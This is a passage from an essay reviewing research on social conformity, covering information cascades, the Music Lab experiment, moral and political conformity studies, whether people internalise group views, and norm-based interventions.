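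*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012), a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, found a smaller bias. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had told participants the true figures. Using those figures and 30,683 decisions, the comment found that people followed others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, compared with 44% in the original analysis. When following their own signal was the better choice, they did so 92% of the time. The typical participant abandoned her signal only when the chance that it was wrong reached about 61%. The third villager above, whose trial had a 57% chance of being wrong, would probably still have trusted it.

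This stubbornness slightly hurts the individual but helps everyone who comes later, because her choice then reveals what she knows. If villagers with balanced evidence followed their own signals instead of tossing a coin, about 84% of villages would end up right. These experiments fit poorly with the idea that people copy by reflex, at least when they have information of their own and nobody minds if they disagree. But Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, also observed substantial cascades when they gave participants an incentive to match other people's reports. Someone who saw only the matching reports could not tell whether people were trying to find the right urn or to agree.

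### Songs and votes

Unlike an urn problem, a question of musical taste may have no right answer. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how copying affects musical choices in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, to a website, later known as the Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were placed in one of eight parallel "worlds" and could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero in every world.

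The worlds produced different hits, though they should have produced much the same ones if downloads had reflected only the visitors' tastes. In the worlds with visible counts, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among the visitors who chose independently. These effects were stronger in a second run that listed songs in order of downloads. One song, "Lockdown" by 52metro, ranked 26th among the independent visitors, first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, if the independent visitors' choices are a fair measure of it. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere.

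The songs' popularity diverged much more than the visitors' tastes may have. Krumme and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed visitors an inverted popularity ranking. Most songs' false popularity or unpopularity became real over time, but the songs that listeners liked most eventually recovered. As with the planted estimates of the light, people's own experience worked against the false information, though here it was strong enough to correct the ranking only for those songs.

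In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran an experiment on a news site whose users voted comments up or down. Of 101,281 comments posted over five months, they randomly gave 4,049 an up-vote and 1,942 a down-vote as soon as they were posted, and left the rest alone. The first person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and the comment's final score was 25% higher on average. A fake down-vote also attracted some further down-votes, but other users corrected it with up-votes, and it had no significant effect on the final score.

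The fake votes carried no information about the comments, but following them may still have been reasonable, because users couldn't have known they were fake. The effect was clear for comments on politics, culture and society, and business, but not for those on economics or general news. Users may also have raised a comment's public score without privately thinking any better of it. People often use ratings as a record of what others like, and as training data for AI systems, so one arbitrary vote can distort what looks like the independent judgement of many people.

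### Whether copying a value is learning

The villagers learn from each other because one seed is better for all of them and their signals tend to point to it. But when someone adopts a neighbour's view of what matters in life, there may be no such fact to learn.

There is still a good case that much of this copying is learning. Many choices that express values depend on experience that others have and the copier lacks, such as raising children or leaving a religion. A stranger's download is some evidence that a listener will enjoy a song, if their tastes overlap. With conventions, the right choice depends on what other people do, so someone who moves abroad can learn which side of the road to drive on by seeing which side others use. And if ethical claims can be true or false, a thoughtful person's moral judgement might be evidence in much the same way as a villager's trial.

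The case against following others starts with Sherif's dark-room experiments. His groups reached stable agreement about how far a light had moved, although it had not moved at all. Different groups settled on different distances, and in some groups of three the members' estimates rose or fell together from one session to the next. MacNeil and Sherif thought that people found erratic estimates uncomfortable and stable ones reassuring. If so, the members of a group can feel that they have found an answer when they have only stopped disagreeing. People also differ in what is good for them, although Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that an option is worth the same to everyone. For example, neighbours who correctly choose the seed with the higher yield can mislead a villager who cares about flavour.

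One way to tell the cases apart is to ask how the copier would react if she learned that nearly everyone before her had been copying too. If she was treating their choices as evidence, she should become less confident. If she would stay just as confident, she is following them for another reason, perhaps to belong, or has since found her own reasons for the view. Participants in these experiments were not asked this question about their values. Even someone who thinks moral truths exist should give little weight to how many people hold a view until she knows how many reached it independently.

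## Group influence on moral and political judgements

In the 1950s the psychologist Richard Crutchfield tested whether people conform on political opinions as well as on judgements of line length. He seated participants in separate booths instead of in a room full of confederates. According to Alshaalan (2022), each booth had a panel that seemed to show the other people's answers but was controlled by the experimenter, and each participant believed they were the last to respond. One statement was that free speech is a privilege that a society may suspend whenever it feels threatened. Franzen and Mader report that 19% of 40 people agreed with it when they judged alone, compared with 58% of 50 people who thought the rest of their group agreed.

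Some people judged alone, and their answers provide a baseline for estimating how many others gave way to the group. About 81% would have rejected the statement on free speech if left to themselves, and the group raised agreement by 39 points. If nobody reacted against the group, 39 out of every 81 people who would have rejected the statement gave way, or 48%. On a question about the country's most important problem, the share choosing "subversive activities" rose from 12% to 48% once the group had chosen it. By the same calculation, 41% of those who would have chosen another answer gave way. The samples were small, and the true rise on free speech could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 57 points. Both answers were also fairly respectable in 1950s America, which may have made them easier to adopt.

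### Five questions in Bern

Franzen and Mader's participants answered five political questions straight after judging the lines, with the same five confederates. In one version, the confederates said yes to the first question and no to the other four, and in the other version they gave the opposite answers. The table shows the percentage of participants who said yes.

| Who should have more power or freedom? | Group said yes | Group said no |
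|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 27 | 3 |
| Trade unions | 72 | 29 |
| Employers' association | 44 | 6 |
| Citizens | 81 | 33 |
| Companies | 46 | 8 |

The average gap between the columns is 38 points. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38% and say it is astonishingly close to their result for lines, where participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time. But the two figures are measures of different things, so their closeness doesn't show that the same third or so of people follow the group on politics as on lines.

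If we assume again that nobody reacts against the group, 29% of people would answer yes to the trade union question whatever the group said, 28% would answer no whatever it said, and 43% would repeat what the four strangers before them had just said. The gap measures how many people's answers depended on the group, not how many people gave up an opinion. Almost everyone can match lines when alone, so a participant who names the group's wrong line has usually given up an answer he would otherwise have given. A student who has never thought about the employers' association and repeats the last speaker's answer hasn't given up anything, but he adds as much to the 38 points as someone who has. Nobody in Bern answered the political questions alone, so there is no way to tell how many participants were like him.

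The gap also combines the effects of two pushes in opposite directions. If they were equally strong, each moved the answers by about 19 points, half the shift on Crutchfield's free-speech item, which compared a group pushing one way with no group.

The swing from 33% to 81% on whether citizens should have more liberties is still large. But the content of the question also mattered a good deal, since 73% of participants declined to give the federal government more power after hearing four people in favour. Franzen and Mader acknowledge that their questions were moderate and general, and that participants may rarely have thought about them. Participants had also just watched the same five people misjudge six sets of lines, which could have made the group look unreliable or got participants into the habit of agreeing with it.

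Franzen and Mader mention one other experiment on political opinions, by Mallinson and Hatemi, with 58 people. After a face-to-face discussion of a local issue lasting 30 to 45 minutes, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information contradicting their opinion. A discussion that long contains arguments as well as social pressure, so some of the 38% may have been persuaded by the arguments.

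### Moral dilemmas in front of strangers

*Morality and Conformity* (Kundu and Cummins, 2013) adapted Asch's procedure to moral dilemmas. Participants judged whether actions were permissible, either privately or after a group of confederates had answered. Capuano and Chekroun summarise the result as a strong conformity effect. It appeared both for actions people normally accept and for actions they normally condemn. But the study had only 33 participants, too few to say much about the size of the effect.

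Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023), in *Online Moral Conformity*, ran a larger version over Zoom with 120 Polish adults, none of them psychology students. Some participants answered moral dilemmas after hearing four confederates answer aloud, while the others answered the same dilemmas alone with the experimenter. In eight of the twelve dilemmas, the confederates all gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier research. One of these dilemmas asked whether a doctor may kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others. Nobody who answered alone said yes, but 15% did after hearing the four confederates say yes.

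Answers moved towards the group in all eight dilemmas, by 8 to 18 points and by about 14 on average, but the effect was statistically significant in four. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a shift of 15 points, so they were likely to miss some shifts of this size. Three of the four significant results came from dilemmas where at most 5% of people gave the group's answer when alone, and a shift is easier to detect when the starting figure is near zero. An analysis of all the dilemmas together also found conformity, though the researchers had not planned it.

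These results can be fairly compared with those for the lines, unlike the answers to the Bern questions. When alone, 78% of participants accepted breaking the arm of a terrorist's son to stop a bomb, compared with 62% after the group had said no. This 16-point shift means that about 21% of those who would have disagreed with the group gave way. The same calculation for the other dilemmas gives between 14% and 20%. The average is below one in five, well under the third of answers that followed the group on lines in Bern. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues had expected the opposite because they considered dilemmas more complex and more subjective than lines. Group pressure may be weaker over video, however, so these results don't establish that moral judgements are more resistant to it.

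One study in another country has replicated the basic finding. In *Online Moral Conformity Revisited*, Fedorov and Steshova (2025) deliberately changed the setting and materials. They recruited 104 Russians aged 18 to 28 and used 15 moral situations, again comparing people who answered alone with people who answered after confederates on a video call. They found conformity overall, and no significant difference between trolley-type dilemmas and factual ones.

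### How many would have changed their minds anyway?

In the first study of *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024), 103 Polish students read 20 short descriptions of bad behaviour at home, such as a woman spanking her child for poor grades, and said whether each person was mainly good or mainly bad. Two weeks later they judged the same people aloud, but three confederates answered first and always contradicted the participant's earlier judgement. Participants reversed their judgements 43% of the time.

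A second study put 138 British students in virtual reality with three avatars. Participants reversed 28% of their judgements overall, 30% when they believed people controlled the avatars and 26% when they believed an AI did. This difference was not significant.

Neither study had a control group that judged the cases twice without pressure. This is a serious problem because the researchers chose behaviour that was only moderately wrong and offered only two answers. Someone who is torn over whether a person is mainly good or mainly bad may well answer differently two weeks later. Since the confederates always contradicted the first answer, every such change counted as conformity.

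Bocian and colleagues acknowledge the missing control group, but reply that moral judgements are fairly stable, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 over six to eight days. That is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that people's underlying judgements follow a bell curve, that the two occasions correlate at 0.65, and that the boundary between "mainly good" and "mainly bad" falls in the middle. The share of answers that would reverse with nobody else in the room is then:

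$$\frac{\arccos(0.65)}{\pi} \approx 0.27$$

This is close to the rate found in virtual reality. It is only a rough guide, and the share would be lower for cases on which most people agree. In one of the 20 cases, only 7 of the 103 Polish students changed their answer. But the similar rates mean the avatars may have had little or no influence. That would explain why human and AI avatars appeared equally influential, since unprompted changes should be about as common with either.

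The paper's significance tests don't solve the problem, because they compare the number of people who switched from good to bad with the number who switched from bad to good. In a case about a cheerleader who booed her own team, more than half of the students reversed their judgement, but the result was not significant (p = 0.894) because nearly equal numbers switched in each direction. This kind of test can detect an overall shift towards harsher or kinder verdicts, but when the group contradicts each person individually, people can conform without producing such a shift.

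The result with real people is harder to dismiss. If Polish and British students change their minds unprompted at the same rate, and seeing the avatars' answers didn't push anyone away from them, then the unprompted rate is at most 26%. At least 17 of the 43 percentage points would then be due to the people in the room. But that figure relies on comparing two studies from different countries, so it's best to treat 43% as an upper limit on conformity in that experiment, not an estimate of it.

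### What makes people resist

*Conformorality* (Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova, 2012) compared how much people conform when judging breaches of moral, social and decency norms. According to Capuano and Chekroun's summary of the published version, which had 97 participants in its main study, people conformed less on moral norms than on the other two, and their moral judgements were also more stable between sessions. They still conformed somewhat on moral norms, especially when the presence of others was more noticeable. Capuano and Chekroun also describe a study by Kim and colleagues (2016) in which 132 four-year-olds conformed more on social questions than on moral ones.

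Later results don't fit this ranking. Alshaalan, Hanoch and Gummerum asked people to rate violations alone and then again five to ten days later, this time on a computer with three anonymous group members who found the behaviour more acceptable. The 50 British adults moved towards the group on moral and decency violations but not reliably on social conventions. Among the 164 Kuwaitis, the type of violation made no difference. Unprompted changes are less of a problem in this design than in Bocian and colleagues', because people used a rating scale and could move away from the group as well as towards it. Alshaalan and colleagues suggest that people in the Middle East may have a broader idea of morality, which includes convention and decency.

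The category "moral" may also be too broad to predict much about conformity. In Bocian and colleagues' face-to-face study, students reversed 32% of their judgements about people who had harmed someone, 52% about people who had been unfair and 36% about people who had broken a social norm. The study had no control group, which matters less for this comparison, but some kinds of case may have been more ambiguous than others.

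A better predictor seems to be how a person regards the particular view. Psychologists define a moral conviction as an attitude that a person sees as grounded in a fundamental distinction between right and wrong. A strong opinion isn't necessarily a moral conviction, since someone can be revolted by the idea of eating insects without thinking it wrong. In *Opposing torture*, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) studied 170 students who discussed torture in an online chat. Students with a stronger moral conviction against torture were more likely to resist the majority, both in what they told the group and in what they said privately. The majority still influenced the students overall, and some of that influence remained in opinions recorded afterwards.

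Skitka's (2021) review describes moral convictions as "comparatively immune to authority or peer influence", which leaves room for some influence. Aramovich and colleagues also measured conviction but could not assign it. Students who felt strongly about torture may also have thought about it more, or had more friends who agreed with them, and either could have helped them resist. Asking people beforehand how far they see an issue as a matter of right and wrong can still help predict which stated opinions will hold when a group disagrees.

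People do not always act on their sincerely held values when they are with others. Capuano and Chekroun report an experiment by Bolderdijk and Cornelissen (2022) in which 93 vegetarians and vegans could sign a petition for more vegan food. When the majority refused to sign, the participants tended not to sign either. A few refusals are unlikely to have changed their minds about meat, so an observer who counted signatures would have missed a value that they act on at every meal.

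In *The Limits of Conformity*, Franzen and Wöhner address two weaknesses of the earlier Bern study by recruiting 201 people from the city's general population and varying how extreme the political statements were. Conformity on fairly neutral statements was almost as strong as among students, but it fell as the statements became more extreme. Much of the conformity on the milder statements may have come from people who had no firm opinion, or who had one but didn't think it worth an argument. Participants also conformed more when the confederates were smartly dressed and had prestigious jobs, perhaps because they took such people to be better informed or cared more about impressing them.

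### Does it matter which way the group leans?

Trolley-type dilemmas set a principle, such as not killing, against a better overall outcome, such as saving more lives. Deontological judgements follow the principle, and consequentialist judgements favour the better outcome. Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, found that people conformed to deontological majorities but not to consequentialist ones.

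One possible reason is reputation. Bocian and colleagues cite evidence that others think less of people who judge by outcomes. If so, someone inclined to sacrifice one person to save five may welcome an excuse to say otherwise, while someone who refuses has little to gain by joining a majority that sounds cold-blooded. The shift would then reflect what people are willing to say rather than what they believe.

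Bostyn and Roets recorded only the judgements people made after seeing the majority, so they couldn't observe anyone changing an answer. Hennig and Rebholz report two follow-ups in *Applying an Advice Taking Approach to Moral Cognition Research*, the abstract of a conference talk they later withdrew. The first repeated the original design with 242 people and found the same asymmetry. The second, with 483 people, asked for a judgement both before and after showing the majority. This time, both kinds of majority influenced the final judgements. There was still weak evidence that people who started out consequentialist responded only to deontological majorities, so the result doesn't fully refute the asymmetry.

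It is unclear why asking first should make a difference. People who are asked the same question twice may think the researcher expects them to reconsider, which could move their answers in either direction. A first answer also lets the researcher account for differences between people, which makes small effects easier to find. Hennig, Rebholz and Hütter (2023), in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, registered a plan for a further test with 389 people, comparing both kinds of majority with a condition that gives no information.

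Results from other studies are mixed. Fedorov and Steshova found significant conformity under both kinds of pressure. But Wolff's dissertation on moral advice from AI and from people found that deontological advice reliably changed choices across nine dilemmas, while utilitarian (outcome-based) advice had little effect, whichever source it came from. Wolff tested advice with an explanation, however, rather than majority pressure. The Polish video study doesn't help much here because its results table appears to count every "yes" as utilitarian, including a yes to saving a murderous president from a fatal peanut dish. The asymmetry seems to occur in only some designs, so I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from it yet.

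In Alshaalan's four studies, other people's opinions influenced moral judgements across cultures and types of question, but their reasons had less influence. This is puzzling if people follow others mainly to learn what is right, because reasons should then influence them at least as much as opinions alone. The comparison is loose, though, since she tested opinions and reasons in different experiments, and the reasons may not have been very good.

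### Following a party

Outside the laboratory, people take political cues from a party more often than from a handful of strangers. In *Party over Policy*, Geoffrey Cohen (2003) gave American students either a generous or a strict welfare proposal. When no party was mentioned, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the proposal, they mostly sided with their own party, and the content made almost no difference. The students denied that their party had influenced them, but they expected parties to influence other people, especially their opponents.

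Later experiments also found that party cues matter, but not that they always outweigh the content of a policy. John Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, found in two experiments that when people had some information about a policy, that information affected their attitudes at least as much as the parties' positions did. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, told some people that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one on the same issue. Many Republicans followed him in either direction, particularly those who knew little about politics. Neither study repeated Cohen's experiment exactly, so they don't show whether his results would replicate. But they suggest that his most dramatic result, that policy content had almost no effect, is not typical.

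Cohen's last study also bears on whether a party changes people's values or only their opinions of particular policies. He found that the party's position changed what people assumed the policy would do and what moral meaning they saw in it. A liberal who learns that her party supports a strict welfare bill might decide that it will help poor families into work. She has changed her mind about the bill, but she may care about the poor as much as before.

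## Whether people come to hold what they go along with

A liberal who comes to support her party's welfare bill may hold that opinion only while the party's position is on her mind. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions*, a laboratory study, describes private acceptance as a "general and enduring internal change of opinion". That suggests three tests of whether she has internalised the view, that is, come to hold it privately. Her new opinion should remain when nobody else will learn her answer, since she might be saying what others want to hear. It should remain when the group has gone, since she might only be relying on its judgement for the moment. And it should remain months or years later. Few studies apply all three tests to the same people, and fewer still apply them to anything as central as a value.

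### Answers the group never hears

Asch interviewed his students right after the last pair of cards. Anyone who had followed the group six or more times had to match some of the lines again and explain his earlier answers. A very few seemed unaware that they had yielded. Others had seen the lines correctly but concluded that the group must be right. One of them, who yielded ten times, had poor coordination and expected to do badly on physical tests. His own answer often still looked best to him, but he "figured they were right". Still others gave answers they knew to be wrong, or stopped caring about accuracy, because they were afraid of looking peculiar.

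Only this last group was plainly complying. The students who trusted the majority had changed their judgement, but usually not what they saw. One described himself as "visually sure I was right, judged that I certainly was wrong". His belief about who was reliable could hardly survive learning that the others were following a script. Asch warned that many students fitted none of these descriptions neatly and that their answers were often guarded. One student who had followed the group on every critical trial estimated that he had done so on a quarter or a third of them. He also thought he would have held out on a political question if he had felt differently from the group, but this is hard to believe given how badly he had misjudged his own behaviour.

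Asch also had fourteen students write their answers instead of saying them aloud. Each arrived "late", and the experimenter let him sit with the group and write while the others called out their answers. These students made errors on 12.5% of critical trials, about a third of the rate for students who answered aloud. When the group chose the line furthest from the right length, nobody copied it, and all ten errors on those trials were compromises. Writing did not make the answers fully private, since all but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the group's answers.

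Deutsch and Gerard's partitions and buttons made much less difference, cutting errors by only a sixth. Another of their conditions suggests why. Eleven students behind the partitions wrote each answer on an erasable pad before seeing anyone else's, then wiped the pad after pressing the button so that nobody could check it. They averaged 3.90 errors out of a possible 24, compared with 5.92 for students without a pad. Deutsch and Gerard thought the pad stopped students from misremembering their own first judgement after seeing the others'. If so, some of the influence that remains in private affects people who have not yet settled on an answer. But each condition had only about a dozen students, so this explanation is tentative.

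Bond and Smith's meta-analysis found that conformity was not significantly different when the majority learned the participant's answer, which seems to contradict Asch outright. But only 14 of the 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority, and the experimenter usually still saw it. Those 14 also differed from the rest in other ways, which can hide a real effect. When Bond and Smith looked only at experiments that used Asch's 1956 lines and dropped four outliers, conformity was lower in private, as Asch would have predicted. This result deserves less weight, though, because it depends on dropping the outliers.

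Bond's later analysis helps to explain the mixed findings. When the majority was in the room, the average effect with three opponents was larger in private (d = 1.47) than in public (0.86), but with eight opponents it was smaller in private (0.75) than in public (1.19). In experiments with separate booths and three opponents, the private and public effects were equal. Asch had used a large group in the same room, where privacy seems to reduce conformity most, and Deutsch and Gerard had used three opponents. This reconciles their findings, though perhaps too neatly, because only four experiments combined private answers with a majority in the room. Bond suggests that a large unanimous group may make people suspicious.

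We can also expect some conformity in private because informational influence, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, doesn't depend on being observed. Private answers can therefore show that someone is not just being polite, but they don't show that she will still hold the same view later.

Testing the same people in public and in private avoids some of the problems of comparing different experiments. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) did this and found both compliance, which appeared only in public, and acceptance, which also appeared in private. Compliance grew with the size of the majority. *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes* found a similar difference in matters of taste. People rated abstract fractal images, saw a partner's ratings and rated the images again.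 They moved further towards a higher-ranked partner when their answers were public than when they were private. The public ratings alone would therefore overstate how far the partner had changed people's tastes.

### After days and after decades

Yi Huang, Keith Kendrick and Rongjun Yu tested how long such shifts last in *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People* (2014). Chinese students rated the attractiveness of 280 women's faces on an eight-point scale. After each face they saw what they took to be the average rating of 200 other students, which usually differed from their own by one to three points. They rated the faces again after one day, three days, seven days or three months. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, the group's ratings still influenced the students' own after one and three days,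 but there was no evidence of an effect after seven days or three months.

The researchers took the three-day effect as a sign that the students' private opinions had really changed, which seems fair, since the students had little to gain by matching a number they had seen once. The study doesn't show that such effects generally end after three days. A small effect may have lasted longer without being detectable, and one number beside one of 280 faces is a very weak influence compared with hearing the same view from neighbours every week. Even over a short period, an effect can persist in only one direction. In *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, 37 children still gave higher ratings a day later to faces their peers had supposedly rated higher, but they did not give lower ratings to faces their peers had supposedly rated lower.

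Social influence on judgements of the motionless light lasted far longer. *Verbal report and judgment of an unstructured stimulus* cites experiments in which people judging alone kept to estimates they had formed with others 28 days earlier, and in one case a year earlier. One possible explanation is that Huang's students had rated each face before they saw the others' ratings, while someone looking at a light in the dark has no settled view to return to. The erasable pad result fits this explanation. If it is right, social influence lasts best when it comes before a person has formed an opinion, which would make childhood and early adulthood matter more than any number of later social occasions. But judging faces and judging lights are very different tasks, and the estimates of the light may also have lasted because nothing in ordinary life contradicts them.

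There is some evidence that group pressure can have a lasting effect on adults' political attitudes. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi cite an experiment by Levitan and Verhulst in which people's political attitudes changed after they met a group that unanimously opposed them, and the changes persisted. There was no discussion, so the group's arguments can't explain the change.

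The longest-running evidence comes from Bennington, a small women's college in Vermont. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb taught there in the 1930s and reported his research in *Personality and Social Change* (1943). Most students came from wealthy, conservative families, while the teachers were mostly liberal. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican, Alf Landon, as did about two-thirds of their parents. Support for Landon was 43% among second-year students and 15% among third- and fourth-year students. Students whom the others considered most worthy of representing the college tended to be less conservative, so liberal views were associated with higher status in the community.

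Newcomb and his colleagues traced many of the women again around 1960, and Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb published a further follow-up in *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991). On the whole the women had stayed liberal. In 1984, nearly fifty years after the first study, they preferred the Democrat, Walter Mondale, to Ronald Reagan by roughly three to one. Other college-educated women of their age preferred Reagan by a similar margin.

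Bennington is the best case for lasting internalisation, and it concerns political views, which are much closer to values than judgements of lines or faces are. The women's views clearly lasted long after college. It is less clear whether they lasted without a group's support, because many of the women later married liberal men and made liberal friends, who may have kept their views in place. Newcomb thought this was part of the explanation. The women were also not randomly assigned to Bennington. They had probably not chosen it for its politics, since first-year students voted much like their parents, but they might still have been unusually open to change. Their four years there also included lectures and reading about the Depression, so some may have been persuaded by what they learned rather than by their classmates' opinions.

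### When the norm moves and the opinion doesn't

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry throughout the country. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed a group of 1,063 Americans repeatedly before and after the ruling. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017), they report that participants came to think other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but that the participants' own attitudes did not change.

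One would expect this if people treat a court's decision as news about their society rather than as a moral argument. But the same article reports an experiment, run before the ruling, in which reading that a favourable decision was likely made participants' personal attitudes more supportive, along with their perception of the norm. The difference may lie in the setting, since a short text can briefly sway people who answer just after reading it, as happened with Huang's students. Ofosu, Chambers, Chen and Hehman (2019), in *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias*, found that bias fell faster in states after they had legalised same-sex marriage themselves, but rose in states where only the federal ruling had brought the change. A norm that people regard as imposed from outside may push their private attitudes the other way, although states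 that legalised early differed from the rest in many respects.

In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Paluck had found a similar split in Rwanda, where she could assign communities at random to one of two radio soap operas. Some communities listened together for a year to a story about two villages in conflict, written to promote reconciliation after the 1994 genocide. Others listened to a soap opera about health. At the end, the reconciliation group had different ideas of what people in their community did and should do on matters such as trust, open disagreement and marriage between groups. Their personal beliefs had changed little, even on points the programme taught directly.

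Their behaviour changed too. Each group received a stereo and cassettes of the programme as a parting gift and had to decide how to look after them. Groups that had heard the health programme tended to hand the equipment to a local official, while the others argued more and were more inclined to share responsibility. If the finding is right, the values people act on can change without their private values changing first.

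Paluck's study covered only about a dozen communities, so chance differences between them are a serious worry. Some of the questions she classed as measuring norms also sound much like questions about attitudes. One was whether respondents advised their own children to marry within their group. Someone who has stopped giving that advice may have changed her mind about intermarriage, or may only have noticed that the neighbours no longer expect it. Beliefs may also follow norms after several years, which a one-year study would miss. *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (Prentice and Miller, 1993) provides at least a hint of such slow change, since it found that male students' own attitudes drifted towards a drinking norm they had misperceived.

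### Do adults update, or settle early?

If adults often internalised the views around them, surveys that re-interview the same people should find lasting changes of opinion. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey looked for such changes in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). They examined 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which had interviewed groups of Americans three times at two-year intervals.

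Suppose Ann opposes the death penalty in the first interview and favours it in the second, while Beth does the reverse. If people update their views and the changes last, Ann should be likelier than Beth to favour it in the third. If each has a settled disposition and her answers only wobble around it, the order of the earlier answers is irrelevant, and the two women should be equally likely to favour it. In symbols, with *y*₁ and *y*₂ for the earlier answers, the prediction for the third is:

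$$\hat{y}_3 = a + b\,[\,w\,y_2 + (1 - w)\,y_1\,]$$

*w* should be close to 1 if people update their views lastingly, because only the latest answer then matters, and about 0.5 if their dispositions are settled. For most questions, the data fitted settled dispositions better. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on questions about public behaviour and prominent issues.

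This counts against the idea that adults' private values regularly change to match those of the people around them, but other people may still have formed those values in the first place. Kiley and Vaisey assume early socialisation in their model, though a survey that starts with adults can't show when their dispositions formed or who shaped them.

One reason for caution about how settled adults are is that noisy answers can make lasting change look like temporary fluctuation. Suppose everyone's views drift permanently, but people differ widely and the noise in each answer has four times the variance of the drift between interviews. The earlier answer is still useful, because averaging two noisy answers is better than relying on one. The best value of *w*, the weight on the more recent answer, is then about 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected for people who never change.

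The other objection is that four years is a short time. Philipp Lersch raised it in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (2023), and in panels that had run for much longer he found considerably more lasting change than the short panels had suggested. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015, too fast for the deaths of older people and the arrival of younger ones to account for all of it. Many adults must have changed their minds and not changed them back. So most attitudes seem settled over a few years, but it seems wrong to claim that adults can't change.

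### Why similar friends prove little

None of these surveys shows who changed whom. It is also hard to work this out from the fact that friends tend to hold similar views. The economist Charles Manski explained why in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993) and called the difficulty the reflection problem.

Suppose researchers score people from 0 to 10 on how secular their upbringing was and on how far they support assisted dying. Anna and Ben both score 5 for upbringing. Anna's friends average 2 on both measures, and Ben's friends average 8 on both. Anna's support for assisted dying is 3.5 and Ben's is 6.5. One explanation is that each person's view ends up halfway between their own upbringing and their friends' average view:

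$$\text{Anna: } 0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3.5 \qquad \text{Ben: } 0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 8 = 6.5$$

But the 2 and the 8 are also the friends' average scores for upbringing. Anna may be influenced by spending her evenings in religious homes and listening to her friends' parents, rather than by what her friends think, and the sums would be identical. Or friends may have no influence at all, and Anna and Ben may have chosen friends who suited the views they already held. Adding more people would not help as long as each group's average view rises and falls exactly with its average upbringing. Manski compared this to watching a person and a reflection move together. An observer who doesn't know how mirrors work can't tell which one moves the other.

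The explanations imply different results for a campaign that directly raised everyone's support by one point. If friends' views influence each other as in the equation, average support would eventually rise by two points, because each person would also respond to the others' change. If only upbringing matters, it would rise by just one point.

Following friends over time gives only limited evidence that they influence one another. *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches* (Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher, 2008) applied a standard method for detecting social influence to American teenagers. The results indicated that acne, height and headaches all spread between friends. Nobody grows taller because a friend does, so the similarity must have come from something else, such as shared surroundings or the choice of friends. A study that uses the same method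 to show that political views spread between friends needs further evidence that they do.

In *Empathy or Antipathy?* (2006), Boisjoly, Duncan and colleagues studied students at a university that had assigned roommates at random, so the students hadn't chosen whom they lived with. White students who had lived with a Black roommate in their first year were more likely to support affirmative action when surveyed later. This is much better evidence of lasting private change than resemblance between friends, and it concerns a political question that many people regard as moral. But it doesn't show conformity, because a student may have drawn his own conclusions from a year of seeing how other people treated his roommate, rather than adopting his roommate's opinion.

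## Telling people what most others do

Researchers can avoid the problem of friends choosing each other by telling a random half of a group of strangers what most other people do. Hotels, power companies and health services have tried such messages, so there is a good deal of evidence from ordinary life. Most of it concerns small acts that take little effort, and most of the effects are small.

### When people notice a norm

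Cialdini and colleagues ran their littering experiments to test the focus theory of normative conduct, which holds that a norm guides people's behaviour mainly when their attention is on it. A driver may disapprove of litter and still drop a handbill because he is thinking about getting home. If something makes him look at the floor, the theory predicts that he will do what other people seem to have done there. If something reminds him of what people approve of, it predicts that he will follow that instead, even if the two conflict.

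In the hospital car park, seeing a stranger drop a handbill seemed to reduce littering when the floor was clean, but increased it from 32% to 54% when the floor was already littered. Either change alone could be due to chance, but together they fitted the predicted pattern, and that result was statistically significant.

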